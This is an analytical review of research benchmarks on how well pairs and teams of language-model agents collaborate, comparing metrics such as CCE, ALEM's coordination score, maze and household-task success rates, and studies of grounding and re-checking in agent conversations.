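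In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. A log makes four sticks, and the staff takes five sticks and a bead that the wizard already holds, so the woodworker needs two logs. After a successful run, the measure, called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, identifies the action that directly achieved the goal, in this case crafting the staff.
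2. It goes back through the rounds one at a time. For each action, it judges whether that action helped to make possible any later action already on the list, and adds it if so. Cutting the sticks and handing over the logs would both go on the list, and so would a message that helped the agents coordinate.
3. A program divides the number of actions on the list by the number of actions all the agents took.

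In the run that *AgentWorld* presents, 12 of 27 actions contributed, so CCE is 44.4%. Calculating CCE separately for each agent shows whether one of them did most of the useful work. A failed task automatically gets a CCE of zero.

| Model | Success | Messages per task | CCE, all tasks | CCE, successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 11.0 | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 26.6 | 0.294 | 0.653 |
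| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 44.1 | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 7.5 | 0.125 | about 0.63 |

(The last figure is the model's overall CCE divided by its success rate.)

*AgentWorld* scores the share of actions that contribute to success, and a failed task gets zero whatever the agents did in it. Most of DeepSeek's low score comes from these zeros, so the paper misreads the measure when it concludes that DeepSeek wastes nearly 88% of its actions and that less than a third of all actions contribute to success even for the best model. When DeepSeek's teams succeeded, about 63% of their actions contributed, slightly more than for Gemini. This doesn't show that DeepSeek is more efficient, because its teams may have succeeded mainly on the easier tasks.

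The automatic zeros also make the measure look more robust than it is. The ranking of the four models stays the same when Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama-4 Maverick replaces GPT-4.1 as the judge, but differences in the models' success rates largely determine that order. The results for successful tasks are less stable. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 wastes fewer actions than Gemini. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the result is reversed, as dividing each model's overall CCE by its success rate gives about 0.54 for Claude Haiku and 0.65 for Gemini. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 individual actions, which is reasonable agreement but still allows for differences of this size.

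CCE can also penalise agents for waiting. Every agent must act in every round, so if the wizard has nothing useful to do until the sticks arrive, its idle actions lower the team's score. Searching a place that turns out to be empty may also count as waste, even though it was worth trying. But the judge has instructions to include anything even somewhat helpful, so vague encouragement may count as a contribution. CCE is a good choice for comparing successful runs of the same task or finding an agent that adds nothing, but it can't help explain a failure.

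The message counts are easier to interpret. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages and spent 26% of its actions on chat in the tasks it failed. But DeepSeek sent the fewest, typically none until the fifth round, and came last. Without communication, Gemini's team succeeded in only 22.9% of tasks, or 17.6% when it had a plan written by people. When one agent could see all the messages and coordinate the others, the success rate rose to 60.0%.

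One agent with all the roles and items succeeded in 28.6% of tasks, compared with 52.0% for the team. The team gets several actions per round, which may account for much of this difference. Either way, these success rates can't be used to calculate a collaboration gap, which requires tasks that are easy for an agent working alone.

### Scoring coordination separately from other progress

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes ALEM, a benchmark that designs some parts of a game to require coordination and scores those parts separately, instead of judging each action. Three agents (a warrior, a forager and a miner) explore a survival world, gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Some targets require two or three agents to act at once. Others require a handover, in which one agent starts a job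 and another must finish it within a short time. The program changes which targets need which kind of coordination each episode, so agents can't memorise a pattern.

The team earns a reward the first time any member reaches an achievement. Base% is the reward earned for ordinary achievements as a percentage of the maximum available, and Coord.% is the equivalent for coordinated achievements. For example, a team that earns 5 of 50 possible base points and 2 of 40 possible coordination points has a Base% of 10% and a Coord.% of 5%.

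These are some of the results at the hardest of three settings, in which the language-model teams consist of three copies of one model:

| Team | Base% | Coord.% |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Agents trained in ALEM for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
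| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 made good progress in the game but scored lower on coordination than much smaller open models. Yet its agents traded with each other more than Gemini's did, averaging 48.9 trades across all settings compared with 29.3. Counting friendly acts such as trades would therefore have given the wrong impression of how well the agents coordinated.

The two scores are partly linked. Agents can't build something together until they have gathered the materials and made the tools, so a team that plays badly may never reach the harder coordination tasks. Poor play can't easily explain GPT-5.4's result, since its base score was the second highest of the 13 models. Coord.% also depends on what the agents know about the rules. Gemma-4-31B scored 8.8 when it had all the information, but only 0.7 when it had the rules of the underlying game without ALEM's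 coordination rules and its cues about which targets needed coordination.

Two scores are particularly useful for finding out what a component of an agent contributes. Tessera and colleagues removed one component at a time: communication, reasoning, or the private scratchpad where each agent keeps notes. They could only reduce Gemini's reasoning to its lowest setting.

| Version of the agents | Gemini, Base% | Gemini, Coord.% | Gemma-4-31B, Base% | Gemma-4-31B, Coord.% |
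|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13.8 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| No communication | 11.6 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| No scratchpad | 13.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 10.3 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Without communication, Gemini's coordination score fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%, while their base progress changed much less. Reducing reasoning lowered both scores for both models, so reasoning seems to help with the game in general. A combined score would have made it harder to see that the two changes had different effects.

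The scratchpad result is less certain. Gemini's Coord.% fell by 4.4 points without the scratchpad, but the complete version's 95% confidence interval runs from 13.5 to 21.5, and each of Gemini's scores comes from only ten episodes. Gemma's score barely changed. The content of the notes may explain the difference between the models, since 68.7% of Gemini's entries contained an ordered plan, compared with 32.5% of Gemma's. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and status, which it would see again on the next step.

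Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams made up of different models. They compared each team with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. Coord.% was lower in all six mixed teams, by an average of 3.3 points, while Base% was higher in five, with an average gain of 1.1 points across all six. Coordination also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 after the models rotated roles and Gemini became the miner. Both scores were below the 11.9 that the three models averaged in teams of their own copies.

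The gain in base progress is weak evidence that mixing models helps. An achievement counts as soon as any agent reaches it, so one strong player can raise a team's score above the average for its members. The team of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B scored 2.0 points above that average, but its base score of about 13.0 was below the 13.8 scored by three copies of Gemini. The fall in coordination is more informative because no agent can earn the coordination reward alone, but six teams are too few to show how general the fall is.

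ALEM's method is a good choice when researchers control the environment and can decide which achievements require a partner. It is harder to apply to existing work, where nobody has marked in advance which steps need two agents.

### Changing the conditions and asking the agents

Process measures can also show how cooperation changes with working conditions. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt four classic experiments on human groups: trading goods, investing in a common fund, choosing a candidate from scattered facts, and guiding a partner along a route on a map. They vary how much the agents can write, what they can see of each other's work and, in two of the tasks, how many agents take part. After every action, they also ask the agent what it believes about the task and its teammates, and how confident it is.

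In the map task, the guide describes a route that the follower has to draw. When the guide could see the drawing, followers erased and corrected their lines more often, and GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98. According to one passage in the paper, however, the guide could already see the drawing in the baseline, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues treat corrections as a sign that partners are repairing misunderstandings. But a follower that draws badly also makes more corrections, so the number of corrections means little without the accuracy of the final route.

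Limiting messages had less consistent effects than Chen and colleagues suggest when they report that cooperation in the investment game fell for all four models. Llama-4's rate fell from 61.2% to zero, but two of the models were already at zero with the standard instructions. With instructions based on theories of collaboration, Qwen3.6's rate rose from 56.8% to 83.1%. The cooperation rate also depends on agents' willingness to cooperate, not only their ability, because the game gives them a reason to keep money for themselves. In one failed run, the agents understood each other and agreed to keep their money.

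Agents' reports of their own understanding are a poor substitute for observing their actions. In the candidate task, groups of Llama-4 agents reported an average confidence of 0.94 in their shared understanding and never chose the right candidate, while GPT-5.5 agents reported 0.93 and always chose the right one. In the investment game, agents with the theory-based instructions cooperated less in groups of nine than in groups of three for every model, but their confidence stayed the same or rose slightly. Asking agents what they understand may help researchers find where an agent misunderstood the task, provided that they check the answers against the record of its actions.

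## Which models collaborate well

The maze study covers more models than any of the other tests described so far. Davidson and colleagues ran self-pairs of 17 closed models and 15 open ones, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The newest of them date from 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation than today's best models. The paper prints self-pair scores for 18 of the 32, with 95% confidence intervals for partial credit:

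| Model | Developer | Distilled? | Partial credit | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 97% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | No | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 84% |
| Grok-3-mini | xAI | Probably not | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 82% |
| o3 | OpenAI | No | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | Yes | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | No | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 74% |
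| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Yes | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | No | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | xAI | No | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | Probably not | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | Yes | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | Yes | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 5% |
| Command-A | Cohere (open) | No | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2% |
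| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | Yes | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 4% |
| Command-R | Cohere (open) | No | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0% |
| Command-R7B | Cohere (open) | Yes | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0% |

(A distilled model is one that its developer trained to imitate a larger model. "Probably not" marks the cases where Davidson and colleagues were unsure.)

The models fall into two groups. The top eight reached the goal in at least 64% of rollouts, while the other ten reached it in at most 23%. The order within the top group is less certain. Five models have partial-credit scores between 0.84 and 0.90, and o3 drops from fourth to seventh if we rank by full success instead.

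The table ranks pairs by how well they did, which also depends on how good each model is at mazes. Ranking the models by collaboration gap would require their solo scores, which the paper shows only as points on a chart. Nearly all the models did reliably worse in pairs than alone. GPT-5 is the main exception, because its few recorded failures came from the program that read its coordinates.

A six-by-six maze is therefore too easy to show how good GPT-5 is. Davidson and colleagues also gave larger mazes to five of the strongest models. Working alone, GPT-5 solved every size up to 12 by 12, with the full map or with two half-maps. In pairs, it did almost as well on 8-by-8 and 10-by-10 mazes as on the small ones, while o3, Grok-3-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did considerably worse. o3 also did very well alone on mazes up to 12 by 12, so its pairs must have had some difficulty other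 than finding a route through a large maze. Longer routes require partners to agree on more moves, but GPT-5's pairs managed this.

### Good alone, poor together

A model that does well alone can do very badly with a partner. In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 96 household jobs, such as laying a dinner table or filling a dishwasher, in a simulated apartment. The agents see the rooms as pictures and have information about what each object looks like and where it might be. Before each action, an agent may send its partner one message.

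Each job comes in two versions. In the first, every agent can enter every room, so a second agent is useful but unnecessary. The team has 60 steps, split equally when there are two agents. In the second, each agent can enter only some of the rooms, so the agents have to meet and hand objects over. Two agents share 80 steps and must be within two metres of each other to hand over an object. The table shows the proportion of jobs completed in full.

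| Model | One agent, all rooms | Two agents, all rooms | Two agents, separate rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open) | 84% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-26B (open) | 76% | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 77% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 58% | 80% | 36% |
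| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 66% | 67% | 35% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 68% | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 35% | 46% | 7% |
| Llama-4 Scout (open) | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-241B (open) | 83% | 72% | 3% |
| GLM-4.6V (open) | 59% | 72% | 1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (open) | 9% | 13% | 0% |

(The paper's list of model versions identifies "GPT-5-mini" as gpt-5.4-mini, so it may not be the GPT-5-mini in the maze study.)

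Gemma-4-31B, from Google, and InternVL3.5-241B, from the Chinese group OpenGVLab, each completed 80 of the 96 jobs alone. With separate rooms, two copies of Gemma completed 79 and two copies of InternVL completed 3.

This contrast mixes the effect of adding an agent with the effect of changing the job. A lone agent never has to hand anything over or remember which rooms it may enter, and InternVL could be bad at either without being bad at working with others. The version with all rooms open is a fairer comparison. In that version, adding a second agent lowered the success rate of both InternVL models, while ten of the other 13 improved. Each InternVL drop is small enough to be chance if we treat the runs as independent. But Liu and colleagues found that two copies of InternVL3.5-241B tried to grab the same object in 21.9% of jobs, the highest rate of any model, which suggests that it does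 have trouble dividing the work.

Gemma's result looks like collaboration because it depends heavily on the messages. When Liu and colleagues switched off communication, Gemma-4-31B's success rate fell from 82% to 18% with separate rooms, but only from 83% to 72% with all rooms open.

Across the 15 models, solo success and success with separate rooms have a correlation of about 0.73, so solo success accounts for roughly half of the variation in how well a model's pairs do. Developers can use solo success to rule out very weak models, but they could not have used it to predict the poor performance of InternVL's pairs.

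### Does size explain it?

Davidson and colleagues report that larger models tend to do better in the maze. Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so much of the evidence comes from comparing versions within a family. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano score 0.99, 0.86 and 0.38, and the three Gemini 2.5 models, from largest to smallest, score 0.84, 0.76 and 0.36. In both families, the score drops far more from the middle model to the smallest than from the largest to the middle.

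The Grok models show the opposite pattern. Grok-3-mini scores 0.90 and the larger Grok-3 scores 0.41. Kimi K2, a very large open model from Moonshot AI, also does worse than Grok-3-mini.

Model size also has no consistent effect in the household jobs, where the sizes of the open models are public. Increasing Qwen3-VL from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised its success with separate rooms from 7% to 36%, but going to 235 billion made no difference. The largest version uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so by that count it is smaller than the 32-billion version. InternVL's larger version did better than the smaller one when working alone, but worse in separate rooms. Liu and colleagues conclude that making a model larger tends to strengthen the pattern its family already has.

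Newer training can matter more than either count. Qwen3.5-9B completed 61% of the jobs with separate rooms, compared with 35% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B from the previous generation. Qwen3.5-9B also did better when working alone (85% compared with 66%), so some of its advantage comes from general skill.

Losing track of long conversations is unlikely to be the main reason small models struggle in the maze. Conversations there typically ended within 20 to 40 messages, and the median message was under 100 tokens, so even a long conversation would fill only a small part of these models' context windows.

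### Does extended reasoning explain it?

Models that reason at length before answering also tend to do better, and maze scores track reasoning more closely than size. GPT-5, o3, Grok-4, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reason first and score at least 0.84. GPT-4.1, the standard version of Grok-3, Claude Haiku 3.5 and the Command models answer directly, and none scores above 0.55. Reasoning could explain why Grok-3-mini beats the larger Grok-3.

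GPT-5-nano is an exception, since it reasons first but scores only 0.38. The comparison also has a serious confound, because models that reason first are often better at solving mazes alone. Their higher pair scores may come from making fewer route mistakes rather than from understanding their partners better.

A good comparison would use two models that differ only in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come close, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained R1 for reasoning. Davidson and colleagues tested both but report the results only in a chart.

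The survival game ALEM allows a more direct test. Reducing the agents' reasoning in this game lowered both their coordination and their ordinary progress. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a clearly larger share of its coordination score than of its progress score, and that result is based on few episodes.

### Does distillation explain it?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that distilled models have an especially large collaboration gap. They point to the drops in performance from GPT-5 to GPT-5-nano and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash-Lite, and suggest that current distillation methods lose some ability to collaborate as well as rare knowledge. For example, if a small model learns mainly from a large model's finished answers, its training data may contain few examples of the large model repairing a misunderstanding.

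The printed scores only weakly support the idea that distilled models collaborate less well. The six distilled models average 0.49 and the 12 others average 0.65, but scores vary widely within both groups. GPT-5-mini is distilled and does about as well as o3. The Claude models, which Davidson and colleagues don't count as distilled, range from 0.85 for Opus to 0.48 for Sonnet and 0.41 for Haiku. Part of the gap between Opus and Sonnet arises because the grading program couldn't follow two agents exploring separately.

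More importantly, a distilled model is normally smaller than the model it imitates, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. The best available check is Grok-3-mini, which xAI reportedly built as a small model rather than distilling it from a larger one. It collaborates very well, but it also reasons before answering, which could equally explain its score. Settling the question would require training two models of the same size, one with distillation and one without, and comparing their solo and self-pair scores.

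### Do closed models collaborate better than open ones?

A comparison of open and closed models based on the printed maze scores would mostly show how Cohere's models differ from those of four other companies, because the only three open models with printed scores are Cohere's. All three are in the bottom four, but Davidson and colleagues treat the Command scores as a lower bound because these models tended to announce success too early. The other 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, appear only on the chart.

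The household jobs allow a better comparison, with 12 open models and three closed ones. With separate rooms, Gemma-4-31B did at least as well as all three closed models, although its lead over GPT-5.4 was only five jobs out of 96 and could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, finished behind four open ones. But the eight lowest scores also belong to open models, so you can't tell much about how well a model will collaborate from knowing that it is open. A developer who needs to run a model privately can choose one that collaborated about as well as GPT-5.4 on these jobs.

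### Do more capable models lose less?

Sun and colleagues claim a much simpler pattern. Across their 11 models and 32 tasks, they report that the collaboration gap shrinks without exception as capability rises. The weakest models lose about half of their solo score when they collaborate, while GPT-5 loses about 6%.

The claim is circular as it stands. Sun and colleagues order the models in their chart by average ratio gap, and they give no separate measure of capability. Any group of models sorted this way would show the gap falling steadily from one end to the other. To test the claim, they would need to order the models by something else, such as scores on an unrelated benchmark, and check whether the gap follows the same order. Solo scores on the same 32 tasks would be a poor choice because each model's solo score is also used to calculate its gap.

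The same difficulty affects a statistical model they use to predict the gap from features of the conversation. It includes a separate term for each language model, which they interpret as the effect of capability. But each term would also absorb any other difference between the language models, including their habits in conversation. When they left one language model out and predicted its results from the others, the predictions ranked its tasks fairly well but missed the overall size of its gap. Developers will therefore have to test a new model to find out how much worse it performs with a partner.

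It is still plausible that weaker models generally collaborate worse. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932, two of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.869 and two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.802, compared with 0.352 for GPT-4.1-nano, a very small OpenAI model that few people would dispute is the least capable of the four. The evidence does not support a steady decline without exceptions, however. Some of the weak models' losses may also come from the puzzles themselves.

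GPT-5-nano reached the message limit in 5.2% of rollouts, while Phi-4, an older Microsoft model that doesn't reason at length, reached it in only 0.6%. These figures fit poorly with Sun and colleagues' claim that more capable models reach the limit less often.

The result about kinds of task is sounder because it compares tasks within each model, so it doesn't depend on ranking the models by capability. All 11 models lost the largest share of their score on spatial tasks, less on relational tasks and least on constraint tasks. This suggests that developers can more reliably predict which kinds of task will be most affected by splitting the work between agents than which model will be least affected.

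### How far do the rankings agree?

The maze study and the 32-task study have seven models in common. GPT-5 has the highest printed self-pair score in both, but it is the only model for which both papers print one. The rates of reaching the message limit in the 32-task study allow a rough comparison for three more:

| Model | Maze, partial credit | 32 tasks, rollouts that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
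| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 14.1% |

The order is the same, but the three lower maze scores are too close together for this to mean much. Sun and colleagues also reused Davidson and colleagues' maze, system message and way of splitting the information, so some agreement is to be expected.

Tests with less in common can rank the same models very differently. Four models appear in both the household jobs and ALEM. In the household jobs with separate rooms, Gemma-4-31B did best of the four, followed by GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-26B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At ALEM's hardest setting, Gemini had by far the highest coordination score, 17.5, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 4.2. Both of Gemini's results are well outside what chance would explain. The household jobs require two agents to meet and pass objects between rooms, while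 ALEM requires three agents to time their actions and respond to rules that change from one episode to the next. Four models is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a good score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

Model rankings can change even within one benchmark. Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents completed 92% of the household jobs with all rooms open, compared with 83% for Gemma-4-31B and 80% for Qwen3-VL-32B. When Liu and colleagues stopped telling the agents where the objects might be or what they looked like, the figures fell to 27%, 30% and 34%. The reversed order could be due to chance, but GPT-5-mini no longer led. Its advantage seems to have depended on having good information at the start, so its ranking would depend on whether a benchmark tests searching or carrying out a known plan.

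A single ranking of models by collaborative ability would therefore be misleading at present. The evidence is enough to separate clearly weak pairs from strong ones on a given task, and GPT-5 did consistently well on the text puzzles. A small test on the intended kind of work, with the information split as it will be in practice, is a better guide to choosing between strong models than any of these tables.

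### Newer models

The newest models in the three comparisons include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but developers have since released newer ones. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 appear in Erdogan and colleagues' trading games, and GPT-5.6 Luna appears in the bomb puzzles of *Sanzaru*, but neither test isolates collaborative capability.

The original 6-by-6 maze would do little to separate newer models from GPT-5, because pairs of GPT-5 agents already solve it almost every time. The 10-by-10 version wouldn't separate them either. A useful comparison would need larger mazes that the models can still solve alone, or tasks in which partners can't simply copy out everything they see.

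## What successful pairs do in conversation

Two copies of o3 finish the maze far more often than two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, although either model can solve it alone. Part of the difference appears in the first message. In one example that Davidson and colleagues print, o3 numbers the rows and columns from 0, copies out its half-hidden map, explains the symbols, and gives its own position as (0,0) and the goal as (5,5). It then proposes a first move, asks its partner to confirm that the cell is open, and asks what the partner knows about the cells along a possible route. GPT-4.1-mini's opening message explains the symbols but doesn't propose a way of naming cells or clearly establish where the agents start.

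A partner can reply to o3's message in the same coordinates and fill in the blanks. After GPT-4.1-mini's message, the partner has to choose a naming scheme, which the other agent may not follow. Many of the smaller models, including Claude Haiku 3.5, tended not to share their maps at all and asked about cells as they went. They also often described moves as directions, such as "down", which makes the position harder to track over many messages.

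### Scoring grounding

To see whether this pattern holds beyond a few transcripts, Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 50 rollouts from each of 53 pairs. The pairs combined 13 models and included both self-pairs and mixed pairs. For each agent, the labels record whether it did three things: establish the start and goal, share its map, and try to merge the two maps. A further label, R, is 2 if the agents merged their maps at the outset, 1 if they did so gradually and 0 if they never did. The grounding score is

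```
X = (R + A₁ + A₂) / 8
```

where A₁ and A₂ are the number of these three things that each agent did. Suppose both agents establish the start and goal and share their maps, but only the first tries to merge them, and does so gradually. Then A₁ is 3, A₂ is 2 and R is 1, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. If the agents establish the start and goal and then just ask about one cell at a time, the score is 2/8, or 0.25.

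Across the 53 pairs, the grounding score correlates with partial credit at 0.69, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in partial credit. Model ability may explain part of this strong correlation, because more capable models may both ground more carefully and make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

### Grounding and planning

The labels also record whether the agents planned more than three moves ahead. Rollouts with such planning averaged 0.75 on partial credit, compared with 0.47 for the others. An agent can't plan a whole route reliably without knowing both halves of the map, so grounding might help mainly by making planning possible.

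Davidson and colleagues examined this with a mediation analysis, which divides an association into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. They fitted two equations, with controls for the models' families and strength, the type of pair, the complexity of the maze and the length of the messages:

```
M = a × X + controls
Y = c × X + b × M + controls
```

X is the grounding score, M is 1 if the agents planned ahead and 0 if they didn't, and Y is partial credit. The estimate for a is 0.689, so agents with a perfect grounding score were about 69 percentage points more likely to plan ahead than agents with a score of zero. Among agents with the same grounding score, those that planned ahead earned 0.168 more partial credit on average (b). Multiplying a by b gives 0.116, the part of the association between grounding and partial credit that runs through planning. The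 remaining part, c, is 0.186, so planning accounts for about 38% of the total of 0.302.

A second version of the analysis lets the benefit of planning depend on the grounding score, X. The estimated benefit is roughly −0.04 + 0.28X, which gives 0.17 for the pair above that shared its maps and 0.03 for the pair that asked about one cell at a time. With no grounding, the estimate is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense, because an agent without its partner's half of the map has to guess when it plans a long route.

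The researchers observed these patterns without changing the conversations, so the influence could run partly the other way. Agents that make early progress have more time to merge their maps, and a rollout that ends after four messages leaves little chance to do so. Davidson and colleagues also calculate that a single unmeasured factor could explain away the part of the association that runs through planning, even if it were only modestly related to both planning and success (a correlation of 0.18 between the two equations' residuals). When Gemini did the labelling instead, every association kept its direction, but the part that runs through planning shrank to about 0.04. The 38% is therefore a rough figure. Changing the conversation gives better evidence that grounding helps, and weaker models did substantially better when they took over after an opening message from o3.

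### Four steps that failing pairs skip

Sun and colleagues started from the failures instead. They asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what went wrong in 700 failed self-pair rollouts, without suggesting any possible causes. A program sorted the descriptions into 16 clusters by their wording, and the researchers assigned each cluster to one of four steps in a conversation. A language model acting as a judge then checked every self-pair rollout for each step:

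| Step | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Every claim comes from one of the agents' views, with nothing invented |
| Asking | At least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact |
| Merging | A message sets out the combined facts before the decisive proposal |
| Re-checking | The agent receiving the answer works through it again before either agent ends the conversation |

(Sun and colleagues call the first step "grounding", which is narrower than the usual meaning of the term.)

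The paper's example of failed sourcing is the street map on which a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns. The agent had written out a "combined map" before its partner had shared anything it could place on a grid, and the false walls came from that combined map.

The paper's example for asking is a logic puzzle about the occupants of four houses. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini each held six of the twelve clues. They revealed one new clue per message and stopped after seven messages, so at least five clues never came up. Neither agent asked for the facts it was missing, and only one of the 12 entries in their answer was right. The agents could also have avoided this by listing all their clues at the start, so the example shows a failure to share information as much as a failure to ask for it.

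In the example of failed merging, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a single step in the maze and stopped. They exchanged four messages but never combined their two maps.

In the re-checking example, also from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one copy did write out a combined map. It marked cell (3,4) as a wall, then proposed a route through that cell and described it as open. A partner retracing the route could have noticed the contradiction, but the same message ended the game.

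In all three task families, successful rollouts included each of the four steps more often than failed ones did. Merging was the best single predictor of the collaboration gap. Of the failed rollouts, 67% lacked at least two steps, and 22% lacked all four. Another 13% included all four, so some failures have other causes.

Sun and colleagues describe the steps as a cascade, in which an early failure leads to later ones. Their main evidence is that the steps tend to be missing together, which doesn't show that one omission causes the next. Asking was the only missing step in 13.9% of failed rollouts, so it sometimes fails without the others. Merging was never the only missing step, but this may be partly due to how the steps are defined, because the partner has little to re-check without a combined statement.

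### How reliable are the labels?

Four experts labelled 100 of the rollouts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The table shows the levels of agreement, again measured by kappa.

| Step | Experts with one another | Judge with the majority of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Asking | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Merging | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Re-checking | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The experts agreed least on sourcing, where they had to find every invented value in a long transcript. The judge matches their majority verdict well enough to compare averages over thousands of rollouts, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to diagnose a single conversation, especially for re-checking. Davidson and colleagues have weaker support for their grounding labels because they compared language models' labels only with one another. Agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.39 to 0.83.

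### Predicting the gap from the conversation

If skipped steps cause the gap, features of the conversation should help predict its size. Sun and colleagues tested this with the statistical model mentioned earlier, a regression that predicts each language model's ratio gap on each task. Its inputs included conversation length, the frequency of words that signal agreement or disagreement, and how much of its view each agent disclosed. The out-of-fold R², measured on tasks left out of the fitting, was 0.475, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average every time. A regression fitted only to self-pairs also predicted the gaps of mixed pairs, with an R² of 0.41.

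We can't tell how much the conversation adds to these predictions, because the regression also includes terms for each language model and task family, and there is no comparison that uses only those terms. The largest terms that increase the predicted gap belong to the weakest models. Among the judge's labels for the four steps, only the label for merging noticeably improved the predictions.

### Instructing agents to take the four steps

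Sun and colleagues then tested the four steps by adding an instruction for each one to the agents' system message:

- **Sourcing.** Give a source for every quantitative claim, either the agent's own view or a numbered message from the partner. Mark anything else as assumed and keep it out of the final answer.
- **Asking.** In the second message, ask the partner for one specific fact before making claims that the partner might know more about.
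- **Merging.** Before proposing an answer, write out the facts from both views and what follows from them.
- **Re-checking.** Don't end the conversation until the partner has worked through the answer again. "I agree" isn't enough.

They ran the tasks with all four instructions, then left out one at a time. The table shows the percentage of the original collaboration gap that each version recovered, with 95% confidence intervals:

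| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint satisfaction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 41.4 ± 38.0 | 52.5 ± 32.3 | 38.3 ± 14.1 |
| Without sourcing | 37.3 ± 16.2 | −2.4 ± 25.4 | 45.6 ± 35.3 | 27.7 ± 15.1 |
| Without asking | 12.1 ± 26.0 | 18.4 ± 21.2 | 28.2 ± 20.5 | 18.4 ± 13.4 |
| Without merging | 30.3 ± 9.9 | 27.5 ± 36.8 | 55.2 ± 22.1 | 36.3 ± 13.5 |
| Without re-checking | 2.3 ± 12.5 | 2.8 ± 37.5 | 29.4 ± 25.6 | 9.9 ± 13.4 |

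Because the researchers changed the instructions themselves, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the regression. Sun and colleagues conclude that a different step matters most in each family: re-checking for spatial tasks, sourcing for relational tasks and asking for constraint tasks. The estimates fall in that order, but the data don't clearly separate the steps. Leaving out re-checking did almost as much damage as leaving out sourcing on relational tasks, and almost as much as leaving out asking on constraint tasks. More consistently, removing the re-checking instruction did the most damage, or nearly the most, in every family.

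Removing the merging instruction made almost no difference overall, even though merging was the best predictor of the gap. Agents that have to cite both views and retrace the answer may merge the views anyway. Sun and colleagues didn't test any instruction by itself, so we don't know whether re-checking alone would recover most of the gain.

The instruction to re-check also gives the pair a review like the one the solo agent already gets, so part of the recovered gap may come from a fairer comparison rather than from better communication.

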